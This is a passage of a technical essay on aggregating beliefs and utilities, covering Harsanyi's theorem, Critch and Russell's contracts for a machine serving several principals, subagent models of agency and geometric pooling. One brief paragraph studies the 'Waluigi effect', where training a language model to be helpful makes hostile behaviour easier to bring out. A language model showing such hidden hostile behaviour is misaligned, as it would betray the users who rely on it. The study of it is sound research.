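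Linear pooling gives the same answer under either description, as long as the members' own beliefs don't depend on the description. Dietrich doubts that this condition holds, because people who start to consider finer possibilities tend to revise their old beliefs too.

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, rejects the updating condition itself. Alice gives a disease a 90% chance of causing no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. Then both learn that there is an outbreak, which leaves Alice certain that it is mild and Bob certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these new opinions, and trusts both experts equally, will give each possibility 50%. Someone who averaged the original opinions and then updated will give "mild" only 9%, because Alice was a poor predictor. Yang thinks both responses are sensible, since the new opinions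 conceal how well each expert predicted the news. (Geometric pooling has no answer here even before the news, because each possibility has a zero from one of the experts.)

Yang would require the two orders to agree only when the experts gave the same probability to every state that the news rules out, so the news can't discredit one expert more than another. Together with the sure-thing principle and two unanimity conditions, this weaker requirement leads to linear pooling. The full requirement, with the same unanimity conditions, forces the group to copy one expert. The result differs from Dietrich's because Yang's experts all advise on the same goal, and the group must follow every recommendation they share.

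### A group that remembers its beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both the group's beliefs and its values, because how much each member's interests matter is an ethical question, while how likely an event is depends on evidence. They apply the Pareto principle only to events on which members' beliefs nearly agree, and this determines only the group's utilities. In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato reaches a similar result by applying the principle only to preferences that remain stable in the long run, as members update on a process that unfolds over time. Under either condition, the group still needs some other way to choose a belief.

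Leaving the belief open lets the group keep a belief of its own. Dan and Eve could pool linearly once, get 0.50, and then update that figure by Bayes' rule instead of pooling again. When the barometer falls, they update to 0.80. No outsider can exploit them by the method above. As long as both see all the news, the group's belief also remains a weighted average of their current beliefs, so they never act against a preference they share.

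Dietrich's theorem doesn't exclude this, because it concerns groups whose ranking depends only on what their members think now. He reports that linear pooling can't follow Bayes' rule, even with weights that vary with the members' current attitudes, unless one member's belief gets all the weight. You can't tell from current attitudes who predicted the news. If Alice had been certain of a mild outbreak from the start, her and Bob's opinions after the news would match those in Yang's example, but Bayes' rule would leave their weights equal.

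Dan and Eve therefore need a record that they both accept. Dan may object that his opinion now counts for less than half of Eve's, much as the shopper objected to a vacation plan that gave her spouse more say over later years. If he insists on going back to equal weights, the stall's probability of rain drops from 0.80 to 0.72 with no new evidence about the weather.

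## One machine acting for several principals (from 2013)

Dan and Eve could act as one maximizer if they used a shared record to set how much each opinion counts, but either could later refuse to abide by it. A machine can keep such a record for its principals, the people or organizations it acts for, and they can agree in advance on how the machine will use it. In 2013, writers on AI began to ask what a machine with several principals should maximize.

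### Harsanyi's theorem as a design rule

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (Mennen, 2013) applied the 1955 theorem to an AI that serves all of humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Mennen assumed that every person and the AI satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that everyone shares at least one preference.

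These premises imply Harsanyi's condition that the AI is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. Suppose everyone is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, and everyone prefers $C$ to $D$. If we mix $A$ with a small chance of $C$, and $B$ with the same small chance of $D$, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too, however small the chance is. By continuity, it can't prefer $B$ to $A$. By the same argument with $A$ and $B$ swapped, it can't prefer $A$ to $B$ either. The AI therefore maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mennen warned that a designer who adds a separate term for equality risks building an AI that makes a choice everyone opposes.

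A commenter noticed that the argument needs shared beliefs. The reply was that the AI could estimate probabilities better than anybody, so its designers should ask what people would want if they had the AI's beliefs. That supplies the shared beliefs, and it suits a machine whose forecasts everyone trusts. But two companies considering buying a machine together may each trust their own forecasts more.

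Another commenter imagined one agent who wants the universe turned into paperclips and another who wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting would must prefer a fair lottery between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain, which violates independence. The agents could toss a coin to decide which of two maximizers to build. The resulting machine would be coherent, but the commenter objected that it would not represent the pair's joint preferences.

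### A contract between principals who disagree

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) let the principals keep their own beliefs. Both papers describe how a machine must act if its principals are to have no better contract available. The results hold for any number of principals, but two are enough to illustrate them.

Each principal has a model of the machine's task. It takes the form of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole state of the world. Principal $j$'s model contains:

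- the possible states of the world, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the machine's action;
- the probability of each observation the machine might make in a given state;
- a utility function $U_j$ over whole sequences of states.

The models must have the same possible actions and observations for the machine and the same number of steps, but they can differ in everything else.

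A policy specifies what the machine does after every possible history of observations and actions. It is Pareto-optimal if it is efficient when each principal judges it by her own model. Critch and Russell assume that the principals have finished learning from each other's opinions and that their beliefs are common knowledge. By Aumann's theorem, principals with a common prior would then no longer disagree, so the interesting cases are those where the principals have different priors.

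The machine may choose between policies at random before it starts, so the supporting-weights argument applies. A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes

$$w_1\,E_1[U_1;\pi] + w_2\,E_2[U_2;\pi]$$

for some weights that are not negative and add up to one. $E_j$ is the expectation under principal $j$'s own model. (The converse needs care when a weight is zero, because the machine may then pass up free gains for that principal.)

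This describes the policy as a whole. To find what the machine does after a particular history $h$, write $a$ for its actions so far and $o$ for its observations. Principal $j$'s probability of reaching $h$ is $P_j(o \mid a)$, the probability of those observations given those actions, multiplied by the policy's own probability of choosing the actions. The second factor is the same for both principals, so it doesn't affect the choice at $h$. The machine must therefore choose the action $\alpha$ that maximizes

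$$w_1\,P_1(o\mid a)\,E_1[U_1 \mid h, \alpha] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o\mid a)\,E_2[U_2 \mid h, \alpha],$$

assuming that it follows the same rule at every later step. One can solve for the policy by starting at the last step and working backward.

The machine evaluates how good an action is for each principal using that principal's beliefs, updated on what the machine has observed. It also multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to the observations. If the principals have the same beliefs, their weights all change by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay fixed and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

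### The cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to getting the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the color.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$.

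The rule produces this bet from equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and Bob's becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The weights are then rescaled to 0.9 and 0.1 so that they add up to one. Giving Alice the cake scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, giving it to Bob scores 27, splitting it still scores 20 and giving it to Alice scores 3.

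No fixed weights have this effect, because a robot with fixed weights has no reason to care about the color:

| Alice's fixed weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving all of it to Alice, so the robot could use the color to break the tie. But it would never give Bob more than half, so he could not expect more than 20. At 1/3, Alice could not expect more than 20 for the same reason.

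The principals don't have to negotiate the starting weights precisely, because the robot makes the same bet if Alice's initial weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. It makes no bet if the disagreement is mild. For example, if Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and a robot with equal weights would split the cake.

Past observations also affect later choices. Suppose there is a second cake, both principals consider its color independent of the first cake's color, and their utilities for the two cakes add up. If the first cake is red and the second is green, the weights become equal again and the robot splits the second cake. If both are red, Alice's weight is 81 times Bob's and she gets both cakes. Each principal expects a utility of 27.9 from the second cake, compared with 27 from a separate bet on it.

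The same formula produced the vacationing couple's election plan. The spouses could reconsider that plan after the election, but the robot keeps using the new weights, so it does what the principals planned.

### A hidden coin

Critch also showed that the machine's policy is optimal for a single maximizer. Suppose that before the machine starts, somebody tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $w_1$ and hides the result. If it lands heads, Alice's model of the world and her utility function are correct, and if it lands tails, Bob's are. A maximizer in this situation values every policy at the same weighted sum that the contract started from. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore those that are best for such a maximizer, for some $w_1$. By Bayes' rule, the maximizer's probability for heads after a history is proportional to $w_1P_1(o \mid a)$, so the contract's weights shift exactly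 as the maximizer's beliefs about the coin do.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because those required the group to value an outcome equally in every state. Here, "Alice gets the cake" is worth 30 after heads and 0 after tails. The coin, which Critch calls "merely a fiction", makes the utility depend on the state. He adds that a person who reasoned like this might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question, when evidence for one view of the facts had only raised the weight on the values paired with that view.

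The machine is coherent, but one can't read its probabilities as estimates. With equal weights, the probability it assigns to the cake being red is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. If Alice bargains harder and gets an initial weight of 0.8, that probability rises to 0.74, even though nobody has new evidence about the cake.

An observer who tried to infer the machine's belief from small bets would also get conflicting answers. Suppose a ticket gives Alice one unit of utility if the cake is red. The machine would give up as much as 0.9 units of her utility for it. If the bet were in Bob's utility instead, the machine would give up only 0.1 units. To predict the machine's choices, the observer needs both principals' beliefs and utilities, as well as the weights they agreed on.

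### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small simulated agent of this kind that moves on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the agent slips to a neighboring square 20% of the time.

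On a lake where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second principal's weight, relative to the first's, by 0.8. After eight moves, this relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and the agent turned toward goal 1. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so her weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. If the first principal had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, one slip would have cut her relative weight to a twentieth of its previous value, and it could still have recovered.

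The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the experimenters gave the agent both models and computed its policy from them. In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one referee complained that this is planning and not reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards it receives. Another referee doubted that people would accept a Pareto-optimal policy they found unfair, or that they could state their beliefs precisely enough.

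In the cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting her beliefs, although one referee also suggested that the rule prevents cheating, because a principal gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and Alice tells it that red and green are equally likely. If Bob is honest, she still gets the whole cake when it is red, since her weight rises to 0.83. When it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36, which is enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real beliefs, she expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 20 = 29$.

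| What each expects (Alice, Bob) | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each principal does better by giving the false report than the true one, whatever the other does. But if both give the false report, the robot never makes the bet, which leaves both worse off. Critch had listed honest reporting among the theory's open problems.

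### Principals with different discount rates

Weights also have to change when the principals agree about the facts but differ in patience. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, begins with an agent that combines two objectives. Each day of play is worth 0.5 to the first objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Each day of work is worth 0.3 to the second, which has a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, the agent's plans have these values:

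| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table. Jackson and Yariv found similar reversals when people chose for groups.

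Pitis proves that the problem is general if the machine's ranking can depend only on the present state. Suppose the machine and its principals satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the machine is indifferent whenever all of them are. Suppose also that its ranking of tomorrow's options today is the same as its ranking tomorrow. One can then work out the value of a future benefit either by discounting it for each principal and adding up the results, or by adding first and applying the machine's own discount factor $\gamma$. For the two methods to agree whatever the principals want, each principal must satisfy

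$$w_i\,\gamma_i = w_i\,\gamma.$$

So if every principal has some weight, all of them must have the same discount factor.

If the machine can remember the past, it can solve this problem by multiplying each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. After a day of play, the weights in the example are 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on scores $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing for one more day first scores 2.68, so the machine starts working. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective. Critch's machine also multiplies its weights over time, but by probabilities instead of discount factors.

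Pitis doesn't think a machine should follow such a plan forever, because it would leave later generations carrying out their ancestors' preferences. He suggests mixing the old weights with fresh ones at every step, though the machine then no longer has a single set of preferences over time. In one calculation, the agent's taste gradually shifts toward occasional play. A machine that keeps 90% of the old weights at each step gives the first planner 3.105 of a possible 3.200, while one that starts afresh each time gives 2.635.

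### Whether the bet is spurious

The cake bet has the same structure as the duel. Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob a total of 40, and the bet gives them 30 whatever the color. If they held the same belief about the color, whatever it was, at least one of them would expect no more than 15 from the bet and would prefer to split. Their agreement to bet is therefore spurious unanimity in Mongin's sense, and the bet would not qualify as an improvement on splitting under Gilboa and colleagues' no-betting condition.

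Pitis makes the related criticism that the contract is socially suboptimal when the machine knows more than its principals, so he thinks designers should try to unify the principals' probabilities. For example, if the robot's maker knows that the bakery sells only red cakes, a robot that carries out the bet will take Bob's half from him because of a mistake the maker could have corrected simply by telling him. Critch had recognized that a principal with private evidence might trade it for more weight, but had no procedure for this.

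The criticism is decisive for a public body that builds a machine to serve people who never negotiated over it, but it has less force when the parties can refuse to share a machine. Critch and Russell have in mind two nations that may cooperate on a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones. Suppose the winner of a race gets 30 and the loser nothing, and each nation thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects 24 from racing, so neither will accept an equal share worth 20. Both would accept a contract like the cake bet, which each would value at 27. Their agreement would still rest on conflicting beliefs, but so would the race, and a race leaves both sides less time to make their systems safe. If someone could persuade them to hold the same belief, an equal share would be better still.

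### The loser's reason to leave

A principal may later regret signing. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, though he could have had half. Desai and colleagues studied this in their simulation by running the agent forward 100 times at each step, in the losing principal's model, to estimate what she would still expect from it. On the lake without slips, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned at the ninth frame, then dropped sharply. On the slippery lake, the first principal knew after one move that the agent would never reach her goal. Desai and colleagues note that such a principal may be tempted to end the cooperation.

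The temptation grows with the number of observations. Suppose a machine receives a long series of independent signals. Alice thinks each has a 60% chance of being positive, and Bob thinks 50%. Both signed willingly because each expected their own weight to grow. If 300 of the first 500 signals are positive, Alice's weight will have grown about 24,000-fold relative to Bob's, and the machine will act almost entirely for her, even though their disagreement was modest.

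Critch and Russell say that their contracts could help negotiations succeed if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. They leave the case where principals keep some control over the machine to future work. A commenter on Mennen's post had already suggested that such principals might study the machine's design and try to shut it down if they learned that they were going to lose.

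If Bob can return the robot to the shop before it hands over a red cake, and Alice can return it before it hands over a green one, the bet is worth nothing to either of them. They could agree to split the cake instead. Indian villages seem to have handled a similar problem by giving more weight to a household that might otherwise stop sharing. A machine could do the same, but its weights would then depend on how well each principal could do outside the agreement, as well as on whose predictions came true. It could carry out the original bet only if, before they knew who would lose, the principals gave up the power to stop it.

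## Agents described as coalitions of smaller agents (from 2019)

The machines in the last section acted for principals separate from them. Some writers on AI instead start with a single agent, such as a person, a market or a neural network, and ask whether its choices are better described by a group of smaller agents than by one utility function.

### Committees with vetoes

People often argue that capable agents must maximize a utility function because an outsider could exploit any other kind of agent. For example, if an agent would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, the outsider can lead it in circles until its money runs out. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) described an agent that can't be exploited this way but doesn't maximize a utility function. Suppose two people share a pizza and change it only if neither objects. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms,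 and neither cares whether the other's topping is on it. They would swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but they would not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse.

As a group, the two people have incomplete preferences between the toppings. They aren't indifferent, because they would refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom even if a free drink came with it. But no series of swaps can leave them with a pizza that both like less, because every swap they accept leaves neither of them worse off.

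Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences among finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. The committee can be built by giving each member a different ranking of the options, with one member for every ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. The preferences that all members share are then exactly the agent's. For the pizzas, two members are enough, one who ranks pepperoni above mushroom and one who ranks it below.

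Because so many agents can be described as coalitions, the description reveals little about how any of them is built. A commenter objected that people who describe the mind as a set of inner parts mean more than that it has gaps in its preferences. Wentworth conjectured in reply that evolution could more easily improve a mind that really had such parts, since rearranging them would never produce cycles.

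Wentworth's main example was a financial market. As traders buy and sell, wealth moves among them, and the market's later choices depend on who has it. Ben and Ana's joint risk tolerance likewise depended on which of them had the money. Traders never agree to give their wealth away, so the market has no preference between two distributions of it. Wentworth considered only options whose outcomes are certain. With lotteries, members with vetoes may accept a coin toss between two options even though they would reject either option on its own, as the vacationing couple did.

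### Trading away the vetoes

Wentworth later decided that he had been wrong about committees. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members can gain by trading away their vetoes, and that this turns the committee into a single maximizer. In their example, John and David have these utilities for pizzas (the last column is added here):

| Pizza | John | David | John plus twice David |
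|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Both agents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. No utility function can treat these disagreements as ties, because mushroom and pepperoni would then both have the same utility as anchovy, even though both agents prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

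Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they refuse either swap, so John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. Before they know which pizza they have, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over the swap to anchovy and David gives up his over the swap to pepperoni. John's expected utility then rises to 2 and David's to 2.5, because they still have a one-half chance of anchovy but now get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

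The contract needs adjusting if they are more likely to start with anchovy. If the chance of starting with anchovy is 80%, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected utility from 2.6 to 2.2. But they can draw lots when they sign, so that David has only a one-quarter chance of giving up his veto. They then get anchovy 80% of the time and pepperoni 20% of the time. John's expected utility rises from 1.2 to 1.4 and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

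Whatever the result of the draw, a utility function now fits the pair's choices. If David gives up his veto, pepperoni ranks above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, anchovy and pepperoni can count as tied, with the pair keeping whichever it has. Both sets of choices also maximize John's utility plus twice David's, the weighted sum in the last column. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever the committee ranks two options but has no preference between either of them and a third. If the members keep making such contracts until no more are available, they end up as a single maximizer.

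The argument needs several conditions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell list. The members must agree about which offers are likely. If John thinks they have an 80% chance of starting with mushroom, and David thinks the same of anchovy, no choice of probabilities for giving up their vetoes benefits both of them. They might bet with each other instead, which leads back to contracts like Critch's, whose weights shift with the evidence. The members must also look ahead when they sign the contract, although the model assumes that they consider only the next swap when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this foresight might come from a designer or from evolution. If the value of a pizza changes as new information arrives, the contract must specify a whole policy.

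The contract must also be binding, because John would rather use his veto once he knows they have mushroom. The right offers have to exist too, because David has nothing to give John in return if nobody ever offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell also challenge economists who deny that markets act as single maximizers. They argue that if those economists are right, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. That may be true, but the fee could be small. Ben and Ana, for example, accepted a gamble between two options they had rejected, and it was worth only \$184 to them together.

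Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that accept being shut down, replied that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. It can make both swaps because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni in other situations. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems supporting this position. A commenter objected that an agent following Thornley's rule adds a preference each time it chooses between unranked options, so it completes its preferences gradually instead of all at once.

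Thornley's reply works better for a single agent with incomplete preferences than for a committee. If John lets the pair swap mushroom for anchovy, David will want to stop there, since anchovy is his favorite of the three. John needs a promise that David will accept the second swap. Two members with vetoes can therefore avoid the loss only if they can hold each other to such promises, which a single agent with the same preferences would not need.

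### Dividing cake by a weighted sum

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, accepted in 2025 that Harsanyi's weighted sum was the standard model of a group of expected-utility maximizers, but he thought it a poor model of a coalition. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and every slice is worth the same to them however much they already have. The coalition gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake gives the same weighted sum, so the slightest incentive could make the coalition take everything from one of them. They could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

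Ngo's other objection is that a coalition usually has to ask its members for their utilities, and they can lie. He therefore proposed that members bargain over a decision procedure that each does best by following honestly. In his simplest example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Members could also vote, take charge of different kinds of decisions, or choose someone else to decide. They can agree on a procedure without foreseeing every choice they will face. For larger agents, he suggested markets in which the parts bet on predictions, auctions in which they bid for the right to carry out a plan, and votes to settle the agent's values. Ngo calls this approach coalitional agency.

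Cutting and choosing guarantees each person what they consider half the cake, but it doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both equally and knows that Bob wants only chocolate. She can put slightly more than half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece and Alice gets almost three-quarters of the cake.

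Commenters defended the weighted sum. One pointed out that if every slice is worth the same to Alice, she should be happy to risk getting none in return for a higher average. Suppose that a day's ingredients can make 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob on some days, and 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob on others, with both kinds of day equally likely. If Alice and Bob always divide the ingredients equally, each gets 5.5 cakes a day on average. If they give all the ingredients to whoever can get more cakes from them that day, as a coalition with equal weights would, each gets 6.

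The commenter added that the all-or-nothing result disappears if extra cake becomes less valuable the more one has. If $x$ cakes are worth $\sqrt{x}$ to Alice and to Bob, a coalition with equal weights splits ten cakes evenly. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets eight and he gets two, and any other split can be produced by choosing other weights. Another commenter made the argument for supporting weights in general terms, saying that merging agents will want an efficient result and can reach any such result by becoming an expected-utility maximizer, if necessary after a coin toss to decide which one.

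Ngo accepted these points about an ideal bargain but replied that the bargain fails easily. While they bargain, Alice and Bob each have a reason to overstate how hard it is to provide them with cake, because doing so could win them a larger weight. Bob will want to leave once he learns that his cakes will always be the expensive ones. An ally of Alice's could also sell the coalition cheap pies on condition that she eats them, which would shift Bob's resources to her.

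These are good reasons to doubt that people or separate AI systems will form a single maximizer when they can misstate their costs or walk away. But they don't show that a coalition gets a better outcome by avoiding these problems. Alice and Bob each give up half a cake a day by always dividing the ingredients equally. Whether the parts of one agent face the same problems depends on whether they can lie to each other or refuse to cooperate, and Ngo's example doesn't establish whether they can.

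### Geometric averages and a lost job offer

Ngo drew on Scott Garrabrant's case against independence. Like Diamond, who objected that a fair group might prefer a coin toss, Garrabrant thinks a group can reasonably care how it divides chances among its members. In his example, a married couple must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If these were the only options, they would choose Boston, because Bob feels more strongly. But Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California, which he would love and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They plan to accept the offer if it comes. Otherwise they will move to Atlanta, because Bob already has such a good chance of a move he would love.

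Independence rules this out. If the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, it must still prefer Boston when both are mixed with the same chance of California. Garrabrant allows the reversal by multiplying the members' expected utilities instead of adding them:

$$G(L) = \prod_i \big(E_L[u_i]\big)^{w_i},$$

where $E_L[u_i]$ is member $i$'s expected utility from the lottery $L$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. Garrabrant gives no figures, but suppose that Alice assigns 4 to Atlanta and 2 to each of the other cities, and that Bob assigns 1 to Atlanta, 3 to Boston and 10 to California. With equal weights:

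| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.44 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 4.15 |

The couple would also prefer some random draws to any guaranteed option. A draw with a one-quarter chance of Atlanta and a three-quarters chance of Boston gives each of them an expected utility of 2.5, so its geometric average is 2.5, which is higher than Boston's.

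An outsider might try to exploit the couple by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant says they would refuse and keep to their plan instead of starting again as though California had never been possible. He thinks that even if they had never discussed the case beforehand, they should follow the plan they would have made. One commenter replied that Bob could do better by paying Alice to move to Boston. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming they had no efficient way to compensate each other.

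Another commenter proposed keeping independence and letting the couple's utility for a city depend on whether the job offer came. That can describe the plan, but it doesn't explain why losing one option should change the value of another. A change in the members' weights explains this better. The plan with the highest geometric average also maximizes a weighted sum in which each member's weight is inversely proportional to that member's expected utility from the plan. When Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the best draw gives Alice and Bob the same expected utility, so their weights are equal and both cities score 5. When California is likely, Alice's weight is about 3.4 times Bob's, so Atlanta scores 14.7 and Boston scores 9.8.

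The couple therefore acts as a single expected-utility maximizer within each plan, but its utility function differs between plans. An observer would need to know what options the couple had when it made the plan and where each member's utility scale starts. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten doesn't change the couple's choices, which is an advantage over a weighted sum. But adding 10 to each of them does, because the couple then prefers Boston whether or not California is possible.

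### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) apply the idea of a coalition to the inside of a neural network. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent acts by drawing an outcome from this distribution, much as a language model draws its next word. Its utility for the outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$, the logarithm of the probability it assigns to $o$. They chose this utility because developers usually train language models to give high log probability to the text in their training data.

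Lee and colleagues combine several agents by taking a weighted sum of their utilities, which are log probabilities, and converting it back into probabilities. The result is geometric pooling, which earlier sections derived from side bets and from a condition on updating.

A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution $P$ than under its own:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o) > 0.$$

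Suppose that an agent has two parts. Both mostly favor working, but one has some interest in eating and the other in sleeping.

| | Work | Eat | Sleep | Expected utility for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry part | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 (on its own) |
| Tired part | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.358 (on its own) |
| Geometric pool | 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.031 | −0.318 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |

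With equal weights, both parts gain about 0.04 from geometric pooling and lose about 0.09 from linear pooling. Each part strongly dislikes the other's favorite distraction. Geometric pooling makes both distractions less likely and work more likely, while linear pooling only averages the two parts' probabilities.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. An average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, and a more spread-out distribution has a lower expected log probability. The sum of the members' gains, weighted by their pooling weights, is therefore negative.

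Geometric pooling can benefit every member if there are at least three outcomes, but not if there are only two. With two outcomes, let $x_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to one of them and $x$ the pool's probability. The gain is then

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

Each member wants its favorite outcome to become more likely, but when two members disagree, the pooled probability always lies between theirs. If they give the same outcome 60% and 90%, a pool with equal weights gives it 79%. The member at 60% gains 0.08 in expected utility, and the member at 90% loses 0.25. If the two members favor opposite outcomes, both lose expected utility.

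Even with three outcomes, some groups can't make every member gain. Suppose one member gives 80% to eating and 10% each to sleeping and working, while the other gives 80% to sleeping and 10% each to eating and working. The first gains only if the pool gives eating more than 80%, and the second only if it gives sleeping more than 80%, so no weights can satisfy both. Lee and colleagues prove that such incompatible groups exist for any number of members. They also show that a member can gain from joining a group while one of its parts loses. If a distribution can be divided into members who all gain, so can every distribution close enough to it.

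The gains depend on the assumption that agents draw outcomes at random. The hungry part likes working best, so an expected-utility maximizer with its utilities would always work and get −0.105, the most any group could offer it. The pool helps the hungry part only because it makes working more likely than the part would on its own. The theorems therefore don't show when expected-utility maximizers would benefit from forming a group.

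The model also uses one set of numbers for both beliefs and desires, so it can't represent an agent that expects rain but wants sunshine. It therefore can't represent the conflict between beliefs and goals that caused the impossibility results. Its members also can't lie, bargain or leave, the possibilities that led Ngo to doubt the weighted sum.

Lee and colleagues use the model to study the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make hostile behavior easier to bring out. They prove that if the weight of a helpful component increases while the language model's overall behavior stays almost the same, the weight of some opposing component must also increase, provided that no other component on the helpful side loses weight. Otherwise, nothing would cancel the helpful component's added influence. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found such components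 in a trained model. They also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be divided into any number of different agents, so a model's behavior alone doesn't determine the division.

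## Whether instances of one AI model share beliefs (2025–2026)

Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found their components inside a trained network. It is easier to study running copies of a whole network, because a researcher can ask each copy the same question and compare the answers. The copies also look like promising members of a group that acts as a single maximizer, because they share the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and differ only in their contexts.

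This suggests an analogy with the common prior assumption, in which the weights are the prior and each context is private information. If the weights encode a probability distribution $P$, an instance with the context $c_i$ gives the event $E$ the probability

$$P(E \mid c_i).$$

If two instances shared a prior, they would disagree only because they had read different things. By Aumann's theorem, they would have to agree once their probabilities were common knowledge. Hanson argues that agents with different priors must dispute the origins of those priors, but two instances could not do so because their weights come from the same training.

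The analogy holds only if each instance has beliefs stable enough to govern its various answers, updates them by Bayes' rule as its context grows, and reports them honestly to the others.

### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could explain a model's answers to many differently worded questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, transcripts of Werewolf (a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies), and survey experiments whose results the model had to predict.

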